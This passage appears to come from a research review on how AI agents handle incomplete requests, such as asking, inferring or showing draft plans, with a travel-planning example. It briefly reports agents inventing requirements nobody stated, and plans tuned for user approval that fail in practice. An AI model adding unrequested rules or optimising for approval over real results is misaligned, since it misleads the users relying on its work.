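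The last column estimates what would happen if the agents got answers to the questions they asked. Huang and colleagues replaced the result of each run in which the agent asked a question with the average result for the complete version of the same task. The gain is large for missing goals and small for missing constraints, because the agents rarely asked about constraints. The gain of 3.2 points from zero implies that they asked in only about 4% of the runs with missing constraints.

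How often agents asked questions depended more on the harness than on the model. Agents in a harness called NullClaw asked in 26.6% of incomplete tasks on average, compared with 8.5 to 10.7% in the other three harnesses. A developer may therefore be able to make an agent ask more often by changing only its harness.

Newer models may also be better at noticing missing information. In April, Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026) reported in *HiL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* that leading coding agents scored 75 to 89% with full information, but 4 to 24% when they had to notice a gap themselves. On the current leaderboard from Scale Labs, which runs the benchmark, GPT-6 Astra scores 65.3 and Muse Wonder 1.0 scores 79.7. These scores may use a different measure from the April ones, so the size of the improvement is unclear.

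### Treating the request as evidence

Sometimes asking can't help, because the user doesn't know about the requirement either. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*, give the example of an online shop whose checkout keeps timing out. The owner asks an agent to add a module that retries the payment. The request logs show that a timed-out payment has usually gone through and only the reply was lost, so the new module would charge customers twice. The owner would object but hasn't seen the logs. Liu and colleagues conclude that an agent should treat the request as evidence of the outcome the user wants, and combine it with any other evidence it can find.

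They also examined 100 real coding sessions between people and agents. In 56% of them, the first instruction left out something that later proved necessary. The project itself contained enough information for the agent to infer 52% of the useful requirements that users added later. An agent that only investigated the project would therefore miss nearly half of these requirements, but asking about all of them would bother users with questions it could have answered alone.

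To test agents on this, Liu and colleagues built 64 software and research tasks with five requirements each. The opening instruction covers at most two of the five, but the agent can discover all of them from files, records or experiments. A simulated user reports the consequences of each failed attempt, such as a customer's complaint about a double charge. The table shows how often four of the models met all five requirements:

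| Model (%) | Full instruction | Partial instruction, first attempt | Partial instruction, within four attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 64.1 | 10.9 | 29.7 |
| Kimi-K3 | 75.0 | 21.9 | 59.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 81.3 | 25.0 | 60.9 |
| MiMo-v2.6-Pro | 81.3 | 28.1 | 62.5 |

The eight strongest models met 16 to 34 points more of the requirements on the first attempt when the prompt told them to treat the instruction as evidence than when it told them to treat it as complete. Adding a separate planning phase didn't help. It lowered the share of complete successes for two of the three models tested, because the agents often stopped investigating too early and then carried out an incomplete plan.

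Liu and colleagues reviewed 100 failed attempts and found some misuse of the evidence in 72. In 21 of the 100, the agent ran a test that showed the problem and then changed nothing. The models' performance also dropped more on research tasks than on software tasks, where a missed requirement often shows up when the agent runs the program. Travel planning is closer to the research tasks in this respect, since an itinerary with no lodging for the second night doesn't produce an error.

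### Why a draft can reveal more than a question

A user can also be unable to answer a question about their own preferences. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *How Should Planning Agents ReSHAPE Their Search Space?*, describe a traveller who asks for restaurants rated at least 3.8. The traveller might happily accept a lower-rated restaurant at less than half the price. But if the agent asks how low a rating they would accept, they can't say, because it depends on which restaurants are available and their prices.

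People tend to state requirements as separate cut-offs, but when they judge a complete plan they let its strengths make up for its weaknesses. Their reaction to a plan therefore tests a combination that they would have struggled to describe, possibly including features the agent hadn't thought to ask about. The agent can then rewrite the requirement as a trade-off:

```
before:  rating at least 3.8
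after:   rating at least 3.8,
         or rating at least 3.3 and meals under $30 on average
```

Zhang and colleagues tested how well agents discover such trade-offs. They adapted 88 TravelPlanner requests and 87 shopping requests so that each excluded some plans a simulated user would accept. An agent could ask the user questions or show plans, receiving at most ten replies in total, before it submitted a revised list of requirements. A separate planner then looked for a plan that met those requirements.

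When the agents could choose their own actions, they spent three quarters of them on asking questions and checking their own drafts, and only a tenth on showing plans to the user. No system produced a meaningful trade-off in more than 39% of its final specifications. A trade-off counted as meaningful only if it linked two features that mattered to the user and matched the user's preferred direction for both.

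The researchers then restricted one model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, to a single kind of action at a time. The two middle columns of the table below give more weight to plans that the user would strongly like or dislike.

| Method, travel requests (%) | Acceptable plans that the revised list allows | Allowed plans that are acceptable | User accepts the final plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original request | 0.8 | 12.5 | 12 |
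| Asking about preferences | 9.6 | 14.7 | 22 |
| Checking its own drafts | 22.9 | 6.9 | 19 |
| Showing one plan at a time | 43.6 | 14.2 | 35 |
| Showing pairs of plans | 28.6 | 14.6 | 26 |
| Correct trade-off supplied | 53.8 | 26.5 | 55 |

Showing one plan at a time worked best, and most of the benefit came from the first few reactions. However, when the same model could mix its actions, users accepted 31 to 36% of its plans, so a developer has no reason to forbid questions.

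The test somewhat favours drafts, because Zhang and colleagues kept only requests that hid a worthwhile trade-off. The simulated user also has fixed preferences, while real people may change their minds as they look at options. In a check with 20 participants, individual choices matched the simulated user's 76% of the time.

The simulated user also had one stated condition that nothing could outweigh, and the agent didn't know which. An agent can therefore show a plan that departs from the request, but it should point out the departure and book nothing until the user agrees.

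### Plans that people prefer and plans that help them

Approval of a draft is useful only if people can tell which plan will help them. Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, tested this with 126 people and 300 mathematics and trivia questions. Language models wrote two step-by-step plans for answering each question. Participants chose the plan they thought would help them more, then received one of the two at random and had three minutes to find the answer. The experiment produced 5,584 comparisons and 4,388 attempts. The researchers judged which plan was more helpful by the accuracy and speed of those attempts, adjusting statistically for each person's skill.

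The plan that most people preferred was also the more helpful one 52.0% of the time in mathematics and 55.7% in trivia. The percentages are consistent with 150 questions in each subject, which would give a margin of error of about eight points, so neither result is clearly better than the 50% expected from guessing. GPT-4o picked the more helpful plan slightly more often, 58.7% of the time in mathematics and 56.3% in trivia.

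With only about seven attempts per plan, the experiment must sometimes have mislabelled which plan was more helpful, and that would pull any judge's score toward 50%. But people were generally about as fast and accurate with the plan they had chosen as with the one they had rejected, and this comparison doesn't depend on those labels.

Participants tended to prefer shorter plans and, for trivia, plans that repeated words from the question. In one pair of plans about the notable works of the film director Andrew Stanton, people preferred the plan that told them to find his "biggest box office hit" over the one that mentioned his "major films". The preferred plan's fault appeared only when people carried it out. Searching for the phrase led several of them to the page for *John Carter*, a flop, and only 67% of those who used that plan answered correctly on the first try, compared with 100%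 for the other.

Unlike the answer to a trivia question, a holiday plan is partly meant to be enjoyed, so the traveller's taste matters. Their approval is reasonable evidence of that taste but poor evidence that the trip will work. If they say they would rather stay by the beach, they are probably right, but they are much less likely to know from reading an itinerary that the host will refuse a two-night booking.

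A developer who uses approval as the only score, or as the reward in training, may end up with an agent whose plans read well but fail when the traveller tries to follow them. It would be safer to collect approval only for plans that have passed the feasibility checks, and to record afterwards which bookings the traveller had to change or cancel.

### What a question costs

Questions take time and can annoy people, particularly when the agent could have found the answer itself. *Value of Information* (2026) proposes that an agent ask only when the expected improvement in the result is worth the user's time and effort. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) compares asking with acting and letting the user correct the result. Correction is easy while the plan is a draft, but expensive once the agent has bought a non-refundable ticket.

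*CAPTURE* (2026), a paper about assistants that remember users' preferences, derives an exact threshold for a choice between two options:

```
ask if   e > κ + ε

e = chance that the agent's own guess is wrong
κ = cost of asking, as a fraction of the cost of a mistake
ε = chance that the user's answer is wrong
```

Suppose a wrong guess about the pet's size would cost $200 in rebooking, a question bothers the user as much as losing $10, and 2% of answers are wrong. Then κ is 0.05, and the agent should ask if its guess has more than a 7% chance of being wrong. If a mistake about breakfast costs only $5, κ is 2 and the agent should never ask, however unsure it is. These numbers are invented, and a real agent would have only rough estimates.

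*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) points out that an agent can continue with other work while it waits for an answer, and that the user is free to help with other tasks if the agent searches for the answer itself. It also matters whether the user can answer the question. *Asking What Matters* (2026) studied 700 incomplete software requests and found that concrete details, such as error messages, were more strongly linked to success than abstract descriptions of the goal. For a trip, "How much does your dog weigh?" is probably a better question than "What kind of holiday do you want?"

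### When to infer, ask or flag a broken rule

These results suggest the following procedure, although no published study appears to have tested it as a whole:

1. List what the request leaves open. Start from the developer's written rules, because agents so rarely notice a missing constraint, and let the model add requirements that are specific to the trip.
2. Look up everything that a tool can answer, including facts that the user wouldn't know.
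3. Infer the answer if one is much more likely than the others, or if a mistake would be easy to undo. Put the assumption next to the plan in a few words. The car-wash experiments found that models also invent requirements, so the user needs a chance to reject it.
4. Ask if the user will know the answer, it could change the plan, and a wrong guess would cost more than the question. Send the questions together, before making any booking that the user can't cancel.
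5. Show two drafts if the choice depends on how the user weighs one thing against another. Both drafts should pass the feasibility checks first.
6. Flag every rule that the plan breaks and every one that the agent couldn't confirm. Hold the bookings concerned until someone has settled the matter.

For the Myrtle Beach trip, the agent would handle the gaps in the request like this:

| What the user left out | What the agent does |
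|---|---|
| A way home | Infers it and includes the return journey |
| The room's minimum stay and pet rules | Looks them up, and asks the host if the listing omits them |
| The kind of pet and its weight | Asks the user |
| Whether the pet can travel by plane | Looks up the airline's rules and applies them to the user's answer |
| Whether the pet can go on the SkyWheel | Looks it up, and suggests a walk on the beach if it can't |
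| Whether to repeat a restaurant | Infers that the user wants variety, and mentions this |
| Whether saving money matters more than time at the beach | Shows two drafts |

The user has to answer only one question in words, which is about the pet. If it is a large dog that can't travel in the cabin, the agent may have to plan the trip by car. If it is small, the agent can show one draft with flights for $1,380 and another with a long drive at each end for $1,050. Both are within the $1,400 limit, so the agent can't tell from the request which is better. The user may have had no preference before seeing that the drive saves $330 and uses up most of two days.

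Suppose the agent then finds that the only pet-friendly room within the budget has a five-night minimum. It should tell the user that it has found no room that meets all the requirements, and ask whether it may contact the host about a two-night stay, look in a neighbouring town or go over the budget. If it instead put that room in a draft and waited for the user to object, the user might approve the plan without noticing the problem.
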